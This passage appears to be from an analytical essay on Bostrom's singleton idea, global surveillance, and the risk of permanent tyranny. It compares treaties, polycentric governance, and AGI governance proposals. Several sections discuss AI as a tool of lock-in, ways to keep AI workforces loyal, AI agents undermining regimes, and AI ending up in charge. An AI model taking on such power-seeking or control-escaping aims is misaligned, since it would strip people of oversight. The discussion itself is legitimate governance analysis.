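A democratic world republic with an army that nobody can defeat, a tax office, and ordinary police who need a warrant to enter a house would be a singleton. If nuclear bombs became as easy to make as in the Szilard story, the republic might lose hundreds of cities while its government stayed in power. An attack that killed 15% of humanity would meet the 2019 definition of devastation without threatening the republic's supremacy in the 2006 sense.

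A plague that killed everybody would also end the republic. On a strict reading, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its existence, so a government that could not stop someone from releasing the plague would not be a singleton. The republic would therefore cease to be one on the day somebody worked out how to make the plague, and having been one until then would not protect it.

Bostrom had kept the two ideas apart in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he calls a singleton "wise" if it is patient and savvy about existential risks, so an unwise singleton must be possible. Even a wise one might be unlucky. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment that everybody has good reason to consider safe destroys the planet. Neither police nor a world government would prevent it, since both would have approved it. He claims only that policing and governance together would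 handle most vulnerabilities.

| | Ordinary policing | Near-perfect policing |
|---|---|---|
| **Several independent powers** | Exposed to lone attackers and to war between states (the present world) | Exposed to war between states |
| **Singleton** | Exposed to lone attackers | Protected against most black balls |

### From 2006 to 2019

The table compares the 2006 note with the 2019 paper.

| | 2006 | 2019 |
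|---|---|---|
| Danger | Arms races, a wasteful race into space, extreme inequality, harmful evolution | Any invention that devastates civilization by default |
| Whom to restrain | Independent powers at the top level | States, small groups and individuals |
| Powers required | Preventing threats to its supremacy; control of taxes, territory and other major features | Stopping almost any highly illegal act; settling the gravest conflicts between states |
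| Form of authority | Any single agency, including a machine or a shared moral code | Strong national policing, with world institutions or a dominant state above it |
| Surveillance | Might help a singleton to form and to last | The main defence against lone attackers |
| AI | A possible ruler, a source of a decisive lead, a tool of control | A tool for interpreting surveillance, and a possible black ball |
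| Timing | "Eventually" | Sometimes before the dangerous invention |
| Recommendation | A good singleton would have advantages; one will more likely than not form | A reason in favour, with no overall verdict |

Arms races are the clearest link between Bostrom's 2019 paper and his singleton paper. In both, he cares more about whether an authority can solve the problem than about what form it takes. The 2019 paper also reuses the example of the lone attacker from his 2002 paper.

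The largest addition is policing inside states. Bostrom had not previously proposed anything like monitoring what everyone does all day. In 2006 he described surveillance as a way to keep a singleton in power, but in 2019 he proposed it to protect people from one another. The same cameras could serve both purposes, which is one reason the proposal alarmed so many readers. The tags would also bypass cryptography, which he had once counted as an obstacle to a centralized singleton, because they would capture what people typed and read.

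Bostrom had also become less confident that the necessary authority would emerge. In 2006 he had thought that history and growing public support might lead to a singleton. By 2019 he saw a faster and more robust trend towards surveillance by states than towards effective global governance. The Cold War had shown that even an obvious danger might produce little cooperation. Both superpowers feared nuclear war for decades, and the world spent more than 10 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, yet it managed only limited disarmament.

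A new danger might also leave no time to negotiate. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments might then have days or hours to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. The 2019 remedy would therefore have to be in place by an unknown date, whereas the singleton hypothesis set no deadline. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that this would carry a risk of totalitarianism.

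Bostrom dropped most of the rest of the 2006 list. The 2019 paper does not discuss a race to colonize space or competition that slowly removes what people value, and it does not propose a machine as the ruler. In 2006 he had counted shared values as a possible singleton, but in 2019 he treated changing people's motives as a separate response, which he thought inadequate. The new remedy also would not solve every problem the singleton was meant to solve. A freedom tag can catch someone building a bomb, but it cannot hold back harmful evolution, and the narrow kind of governance he defended in 2019 would not necessarily have the power to impose a worldwide tax for that purpose.

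Bostrom did not predict in 2019 that the world would adopt his remedy, and he was careful about recommending it. He wrote that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He gave no probability and left open whether the reasons for these measures outweigh the reasons against them. At the TED conference that year, according to Futurism, he spoke of "massive risks" in both remedies and said he was only pointing out that they might be the only way to survive a black ball. He suggested starting with background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and a few closely monitored companies that would make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a machine for it. None of this requires a singleton or a freedom tag, but he warned that such measures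 would cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

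## The danger of bad rule that cannot be undone

An authority that could stop every attacker and overrule every state could also stop anyone from replacing it. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks had already listed two such governments among the ways humanity might lose its future. One was a religious or ecological movement that took over the world and permanently ended technological progress. The other was an intolerant regime that kept advanced technology but used it to do only a small part of the good it made possible.

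In the 2006 note, Bostrom wrote that a major risk of creating a singleton is that it could turn bad. States can turn bad too, but if a singleton does, so does the whole civilization. He listed several processes that limit the harm one bad state can do. More successful rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, foreign technology may spread into it, and better-run countries may inspire reform or revolution. All of these depend on other independent states, so none would work against a bad singleton.

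### How outsiders have corrected bad governments

Competition can force a government to reform. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, and Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs five years later, partly because the defeat had shown how far the country had fallen behind.

Foreign invasion can remove a ruler whom nobody at home can. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point about Hitler in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator. Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted.

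Emigration deprives a government of workers and publicly shows their discontent. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands more East Germans left that way, and two months later their government opened the Wall. The possibility of leaving also restrains governments that want to keep their taxpayers. Nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government, as noted in a Cato Institute essay.

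Foreign technology can change a country that has tried to keep it out. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give this example in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long future regimes might last.

Outside pressure on a bad government is slow and often fails. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, next to a South Korea that is now far richer. But North Korea's failure has not stopped people in other countries from living well, and South Korea remains a visible alternative.

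### Why the worst regimes did not last

The last item on Bostrom's list, the example of better-run countries, is central to Caplan's account of how communist totalitarianism ended. Caplan calls governments totalitarian if they try to remake how people behave, not merely to stay in power. By his count, such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He mostly concludes that they did not last long because of luck, rather than because their end was inevitable.

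Caplan's evidence is that communist rule was very secure when it was at its worst. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and still ruled until they died. Conditions were much better when reform began, and reform came from new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners for the top job in 1985, instead of choosing Gorbachev.

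New leaders softened largely because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as Albania did, but then it stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian regime therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to outside influence and falling behind its rivals.

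A world regime would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no other society for its officials to compare it with. It could even stagnate on purpose. Lasting tyranny does not strictly require a singleton, however. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states sharing the world, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the last century, though one of them might liberalize and make the others look bad.

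Caplan is more doubtful than Bostrom that surveillance could make a regime permanent. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid, and the real threat to the regime came from officials who had privately stopped believing. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that would keep such people out of the party, drugs that would make everybody docile, and treatments that would keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

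The evidence on whether ending ageing would prolong dictatorships is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power before they die of old age. But Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan is concerned with rulers like them.

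Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that the estimate involves a good deal of guesswork.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
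| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250. If a partial merger of countries is at least as dangerous as no merger, Caplan's estimates allow at most about a 20% chance of a world government in this period, because a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 5%. Bostrom thought that a singleton was more likely than not, though he set no deadline and did not mean only world governments. Someone who accepted Caplan's 25% but gave a single world state more than an even chance within the thousand years would have to put the overall danger above 12%.

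In correspondence that Caplan reports in a footnote, Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does, since it could stop anybody from seizing the world. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but might later decay, with no free country left as a safety valve. He thought it highly implausible that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the rest. If AI does make such a seizure possible, Bostrom's objection becomes much stronger.

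### What artificial intelligence could preserve

Caplan's regimes ended because people died, changed their minds or lost their nerve. *AGI and Lock-in* considers what would happen if AI filled every important role instead. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It concludes that a dominant regime could then keep its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would be lock-in, a state of the world that is practically impossible to reverse.

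The regime would first have to preserve its goals. Later generations can argue about what a written constitution means, but the regime could store a complete copy of an AI trained on the founders' views and ask it about cases the founders never imagined. Extra copies would protect the AI from damage. Suppose the regime keeps nine copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and every year restores all of them to the version most of them share. A corrupted version could be restored only if at least five copies failed in the same year, which has a probability of about 1 in 80 million if failures are independent. The goals would then have about a 99% chance of surviving a million years.

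The regime would also need staff who stayed loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. This is the least certain part of the argument, because people do not yet know how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. Even if they learn how, an AI's values might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, so new experiences could change them. To prevent this, the regime could put hard decisions to a vote among systems with different histories, or forbid lines of thought that tended to cause doubt, including most of philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a regime using such methods could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

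Finally, the regime would have to defend itself. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a decade at the faster rate would bring the annual cost below $300.

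Even that much surveillance might be unnecessary. The regime would mainly have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. It would have little reason to censor anyone, because people who hated it could no longer do anything about it. Preventive policing in Bostrom's 2019 paper is also meant to prevent the use of such weapons, so a society that had built his remedy would already have much of the equipment needed for lock-in.

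Very little could interrupt such a regime. Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that it would still face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. A stronger reason to doubt permanent rule is that *AGI and Lock-in* covers what will be feasible and says little about whether anyone will do it. But a government would not have to decide on permanence at the start. It could secure its rule for a few decades and extend the period later, once it had the technology and was surer of what it wanted.

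In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists institutions enforced by AGI and a global concentration of power among events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects. He is not very confident that they will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence.

A singleton would require power to be much more concentrated than it is today. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income, no company earns as much as 1%, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives reason not to rely on those democracies as a safeguard. It compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features which help authoritarian rule, such as centralized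 data and gaps in oversight, are not confined to authoritarian regimes and do not require especially advanced AI. Even if Caplan is right that a world government would begin democratically, it might therefore acquire the tools of a dictatorship while still holding elections.

There is also a case that AI will weaken dictators. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), autonomous AI agents could break the law and undermine a regime, and no threat or punishment could make them obey. Automation would leave dictators with growing numbers of redundant and angry citizens, and competition for technological leadership ties their states to the booms and busts of the world economy.

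A world regime would face no competitors, and public anger would threaten it less if its police and workers were machines. Losing control of its AI would be a more serious problem. But that would not necessarily lead to a freer regime, since the AI might end up in charge.

### Could surveillance create the attackers it is meant to stop?

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade and Bostrom's co-editor, thinks the 2019 remedy might increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Bostrom had said little about who belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of would-be destroyers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them.

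Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and, after years of persecution, invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments gradually expand surveillance, society becomes more totalitarian, more people come to hate it, and the larger threat seems to justify still more surveillance. He therefore wants policymakers to give extra priority to reducing the threat of totalitarianism, and to try to deradicalize potential attackers.

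A novel is weak evidence, and even in this one Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity through radical environmentalism. But the mechanism is plausible, and its importance depends on how well the surveillance works. If police stopped 99% of the 7,700 would-be attackers in the earlier example, 77 would succeed. If resentment doubled the number of attackers, 154 would succeed, still far fewer than 7,700. But if police stopped only half of the attackers, the doubling would bring the number of successful attacks back to 7,700, the same as with no surveillance. The argument is therefore strongest against mediocre surveillance, which countries would probably have for years before they had anything better.

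The number of attempts also matters a great deal if one attack could kill everyone. A system that gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving all 7,700 attempts would give it only an 81% chance of surviving twice as many.

Ćirković does not reject Bostrom's proposal outright. In a note, he defends it against critics, saying that its totalitarian potential grows in proportion to the threat and that universal monitoring might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough. He offers his own measures as additions to the proposal that governments could start on now.

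### Safeguards inside a singleton

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies. This could restore some of the lost checks on bad rule, because people could move from a badly run region to a better one and officials could see which policies worked, as long as the regions really differed and news travelled freely. It would not restore the threat of invasion, because no region could defeat the central authority. A bad ruler at the centre could also abolish the differences, so this safeguard would work better against bad regional rule than against a bad singleton.

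A minimal authority, like the barely noticeable machine Bostrom imagined in 2006, seems safer because it would have fewer powers to abuse. Robert Wright, whose book Bostrom had cited, asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which an inspector might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this kind of argument best-case thinking. He expects limited bodies to grow, so that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' economic policy.

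A machine with fixed goals might resist that temptation better than an organization of people. But if its makers chose the wrong goals, the mistake would be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise, an institution that allows change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This institution would be stable without locking in any particular policy, although it would still need to protect the voting itself.

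Surveillance could also run in both directions. In 2019 Bostrom called a monitoring system that a government builds but leaves mostly switched off "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might switch it on. To reduce this risk, he proposed "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must all approve before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes a similar rule for military AI, which would need several independent authorizations for extreme action. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, so that no branch could outmatch the others.

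The number of keys matters less than whether the keyholders are independent of each other. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and a would-be tyrant has a 10% chance of gaining control of each one. If these chances are independent, the tyrant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five keys. If one party appoints all five bodies, the chance could be close to 10%.

Requiring every key also makes the system less useful in an emergency. If each body approves a justified request 95% of the time, all five approve it only 77% of the time. Requiring any three of the five raises this to more than 99%, but also raises the tyrant's chance to almost 1%.

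### Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

In the same 2019 paper, Bostrom acknowledged that a world government could be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology captured it, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. He also feared that constant recording would make people bland and conventional. But he argued that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against devastation. He also thought a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, if it forestalled a more reckless one during a crisis.

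Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have usually exaggerated doomsday threats and underrated doing nothing. On Econlib in 2008, he warned that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could easily prepare the way for a greater one. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarians might capture institutions built to control dangerous technologies, though it does not consider this particularly likely.

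A comparison requires the probability of each disaster with and without the authority, and an estimate of how bad each would be, which depends largely on whether people could recover. In the example below, the chance of a catastrophe over the next thousand years is 30% without a world authority and 10% with one. For tyranny, the example uses Caplan's figures of 0.1% without one and 25% with one. Harm is scored at 100 points for losing the whole future, 80 for permanent tyranny, and 5 for either disaster if humanity eventually recovers. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the harm scores are invented for the example.

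| Catastrophe | Tyranny | Expected loss without the authority | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Permanent | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Recoverable | Permanent | 1.6 | 20.5 |
| Extinction | Eventually ends | 30.0 | 11.3 |
| Recoverable | Eventually ends | 1.5 | 1.8 |

In the first row, for example, the loss with the authority is 10% of 100 plus 25% of 80. This is almost the same as the loss without it, even though the authority cuts the risk of extinction by two thirds. Safeguards that halved the chance of tyranny would reduce the loss to 20 and make the authority clearly worth having. But Caplan suggests that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and counting it as a loss of more than 80 would make the authority the worse choice in the first row.

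The second row is a problem for Bostrom's 2019 argument. Civilization could probably recover from a disaster near his threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of the world's people, so preventing one would not justify accepting a large risk of permanent tyranny. The case for a world authority is much stronger if an invention could kill everyone, or if tyrannies would still eventually collapse.

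Two of the assumptions may also be too favourable to the authority. Caplan's estimates describe worlds that happen to have one country or many, so they do not show what would follow from creating an authority on purpose. And a tyranny might be bad at preventing catastrophes, because its subjects are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan grants that tyrannies are good at tasks that need brute force, as the speed of Stalin's atomic bomb project showed, but the policing Bostrom wants also depends on noticing dangers early.

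The table also leaves out the value of waiting. Countries that put off creating an authority can still create one later, but nobody could undo a locked-in tyranny. This favours delay as long as people would have enough warning of the danger to act, and Bostrom thinks they may not.

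## Whether the dangers could be met without a single authority

If separate states could handle the same dangers by agreement, nobody would have to weigh tyranny against catastrophe. In 2006 Bostrom claimed only that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" without a single authority at the top. States' decades of experience with ozone depletion and the spread of nuclear weapons are a fair test of what treaties can do, as long as a successful treaty isn't counted as a singleton.

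### An ozone treaty that survived cheating

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, spray cans and foam for decades before chemists found that these gases destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and they have phased out almost 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it bans. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

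The strongest country, the United States, had little reason to refuse the cuts. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in, or $1.4 trillion if none did. Most of the benefit was the value placed on avoided deaths from skin cancer over more than a century, so the figures are uncertain, but even the lower benefit was more than 60 times the cost. Unlike a state in the arms race table, the United States was better off making the cuts regardless of what other countries did.

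Other countries had less to gain, so the negotiators changed their incentives. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost more of its market each time another joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money for new equipment. It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes.

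Some producers cheated anyway. Annual emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, rose by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists who monitor the atmosphere announced this in 2018 and later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019. The increase was roughly 4% of peak emissions in the late 1980s, so the damage was small.

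Late detection would be more dangerous with a self-replicating technology. Six years passed between the first extra emissions and their discovery, but the harm grew only as fast as the factories could work. A plague whose cases double every three days grows a thousandfold in a month without further action by the person who released it.

### What non-proliferation has and hasn't stopped

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. At the start of 2025, nine countries had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and then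 joined the treaty.

Nuclear weapons can be controlled mainly because the materials are scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and its inspectors check that no such amount goes missing from civilian plants. Countries that accept inspection get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Many also had a powerful ally to protect them, which gave them less reason to want a bomb.

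The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason nuclear weapons did not spread further. In the 1970s the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea, which both depended on it for their defence, to stop working towards a bomb. The Soviet Union was just as keen to keep West Germany from getting one. Non-proliferation therefore shows that two hostile superpowers can cooperate without a world government, but also that it helps a great deal if the strongest states are willing to put pressure on the others.

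Nuclear controls have been weakest at stopping states from copying the technology. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs were easy to pass on, but the buyers still had to build and hide large plants.

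Limiting the spread of weapons helps a lot even if some countries still acquire them. Suppose each nuclear power has an independent 0.1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one war is about 36% with nine such powers and 71% with 25. But even 36% is intolerable if the war would end civilization. Also, neither treaty was designed to stop a private person working alone.

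| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Self-replicating or easily copied technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | A few large companies | Governments with large plants | Possibly thousands of people |
| What inspectors can track | Gas in the air, trade | Uranium and plutonium | Often very little |
| Harm from one violation | Small | A city, or a war | Possibly global |
| Reward for complying | Substitutes, money, trade | Civilian reactors, allies' protection | Often none, if the useful and dangerous versions are the same |
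| Time to respond | Years | Months or years | Perhaps days |

Advanced AI fits partly in the second column and partly in the third. Training a leading model takes large data centres and chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors could count chips much as they now weigh plutonium. But the finished model is a file, which a thief could copy.

### Hanson's doubts about the trend

All of this assumes that the third column describes a real and growing danger. Robin Hanson questioned this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper of the same name. Hanson had never seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, aircraft or computers, though many people in the technology industry thought they could.

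He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that one person can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. (A co-pilot killed 149 others by crashing an airliner in 2015, but an arsonist might have killed as many in a crowded wooden theatre in 1800.) He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay for it.

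The missing trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bostrom's urn model does not imply that there would be one. Every draw could be harmless until the first black ball. A long safe record is still some evidence that black balls are rare. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions without a black ball, and that they began with no idea how common black balls are. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next invention is a black ball is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 is black is 1,000/2,001, or about a half. Both figures depend on future inventions being similar to past ones, which is the point in dispute.

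Hanson also objected that designing institutions around unlikely extremes might be unwise, just as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". In some extreme scenarios stronger government is itself the disaster, and nobody knows how to weigh these against the others. He preferred to improve the quality of governance first, so that people could gain more of its benefits with fewer of its harms.

Hanson came to see that better methods of government could also serve bad ends. He had long thought that a world government was fairly likely eventually, and had worried that it might rot, destroy civilization or forbid the settlement of space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he missed the most worrying case, a world government that is competent but has bad values. His own proposal of "futarchy", in which people vote on what they want and betting markets decide which policies would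 achieve it, could help to create such a government.

### Defences that anyone can use

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed reducing the harm attackers can do instead of controlling everyone who might attack. He called the idea d/acc. According to imToken, a maker of cryptocurrency software, the "d" stands for defence, decentralization and democracy, and the "acc" for acceleration. The idea is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on defences that people can run themselves, so that nobody has to trust a central protector.

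Disease shows how countries could meet a danger without a single authority, since none needs another's permission to install air filters. If each infected person infects five others, an outbreak shrinks once transmission falls by more than 80%. Suppose cleaner indoor air, better masks and rapid testing each halve transmission. Any two would still leave each case infecting 1.25 others, so the outbreak would keep growing, but all three would cut that number to about 0.6 and the outbreak would die out, whoever started it and wherever they live.

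An attacker, however, can adapt to the defences. Someone who could make a virus that infects twelve people per case would defeat those three measures, since each case would still infect 1.5 others on average. Some inventions may allow no defence. Air filters would not protect against the easily made nuclear bomb in Bostrom's Szilard story, and moving everyone out of the cities would be a poor defence.

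Buterin seems to accept that defences may not arrive in time for advanced AI. His January 2025 update, as Coinlive summarizes it, proposes legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a global "soft pause" on industrial hardware. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. AI chips would run only while three international bodies renewed their approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured country.

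This power is surprisingly centralized for a plan that CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* describes as favouring defensive technology over centralized control. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI, but it could do nothing else. A country able to make its own chips could also leave out the lock.

### Many overlapping authorities

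The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying people who had solved coordination problems without a central authority. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers could count one another's cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. In and around Indianapolis in the early 1970s, she found that small police departments generally served their neighbourhoods better than the large city force served similar ones.

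Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has many decision-making centres that overlap but are formally independent. She later applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and regions should not wait for a global treaty, because many emissions cuts also bring them local benefits such as cleaner air.

The main advantage of dividing control over dangerous inventions among several bodies is that several imperfect checks can do better than one good one. Suppose somebody planning to make a plague has to get past an employer, an insurer, a DNA supplier, a national regulator and a foreign intelligence service. If each has an independent 80% chance of noticing, all five would miss the plot once in 3,125 attempts (0.2⁵), while a single world agency that caught 99% of plots would miss one in 100. Dividing the checks also prevents anyone from capturing all five by seizing one office.

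The figure no longer holds if the checks all miss the same people. If one plotter in 100 works at home with ordinary supplies and never encounters any of the checks, the system misses at least one in 100, however many authorities it has. Ostrom's successful communities also relied on penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. Such penalties suit a farmer who grazes one cow too many and will return next summer, but there is no opportunity for a second warning once someone has released a replicator. Ostrom did not think polycentric systems could solve every problem, and her best cases involve neighbours who can watch one another and expect to go on living together.

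### Torres: only a machine could cope

Phil Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, draws the opposite conclusion. The book chapter *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) begins with a dilemma. New technologies are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented means of attack. Some scholars respond that states should become a little less liberal and watch their citizens more closely. But the same technologies weaken the state's ability to enforce the law, so citizens might give up their privacy and still not be safe.

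Torres currently sees only one plausible way out, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract. In traditional social contract theory, people accept a government's authority in return for protection. If no human government can protect them, something more capable has to do it.

The first half of the dilemma may be too pessimistic, because technology also strengthens the police. Bostrom's freedom tag would be useless without AI to watch the recordings, and a state with that AI could enforce far more than any state can today.

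The larger difficulty is building the machine. Torres presents the argument as a new reason to work on the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence benefits people. But the remedy works only if somebody solves that problem before the dangerous technologies spread and before a rival builds an unfriendly machine. Suppose that a friendly supersingleton would make civilization safe and an unfriendly one would destroy it. A machine with a 30% chance of being friendly is then a better bet than human institutions if they have a 20% chance of getting civilization through, but a much worse bet if they have a 60% chance. People may also be able to raise the machine's chance of being friendly by waiting, provided human institutions last that long.

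### Where Bostrom stands now

Bostrom's recent proposals are much more modest than a supersingleton. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments worldwide buy their shares. The country where a company is based would regulate it and could stop it from releasing a product or even developing more advanced models, but would promise not to seize the company. In a preamble, Bostrom calls the proposal "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

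Foreign shareholders would get some of the profits and some of the votes, so rival countries might feel less need to race. Bostrom compares the result with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. The difference is small, and the coefficient is a better measure of who gets the money than of who can stop the machine.

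One of Bostrom's suggested safeguards resembles Buterin's. Each of several countries would hold a key, and an AGI company's data centres would shut down unless enough of them kept sending approval. If twelve countries held keys and five approvals were needed, any eight countries could halt the company by withholding theirs. Buterin wants the keys to slow AI down everywhere, but Bostrom proposes them to deter the host government from confiscating what foreigners own.

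Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. He sees a case for one if the leading developer needs time to make its system safe without a competitor close behind. The United States could then license a single company and press other countries to ban their own projects. If that worked, the American government would have gone a long way towards becoming a singleton. Bostrom doubts that the United States and China would now close their own projects in favour of a joint one. He notes that an international project does not by itself prevent rivals. When Western countries set up the satellite consortium Intelsat, the Soviet Union and its allies created Intersputnik.

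Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also takes Intelsat as a model but is closer to Bostrom's earlier position. It argues that most of the benefit of an international project would come from giving it a monopoly on AGI development while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Bostrom thinks an agency like the IAEA could take years or decades to develop and might still struggle to enforce its rules. He wants something that could start now, with international rules forming around it.

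Bostrom's next paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is warier still of central control. In it, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. If they have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. More detailed versions of the model often favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. The paper deliberately leaves out future generations, whose loss was central to his 2002 definition of existential risk, so he has not necessarily changed his mind about them. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

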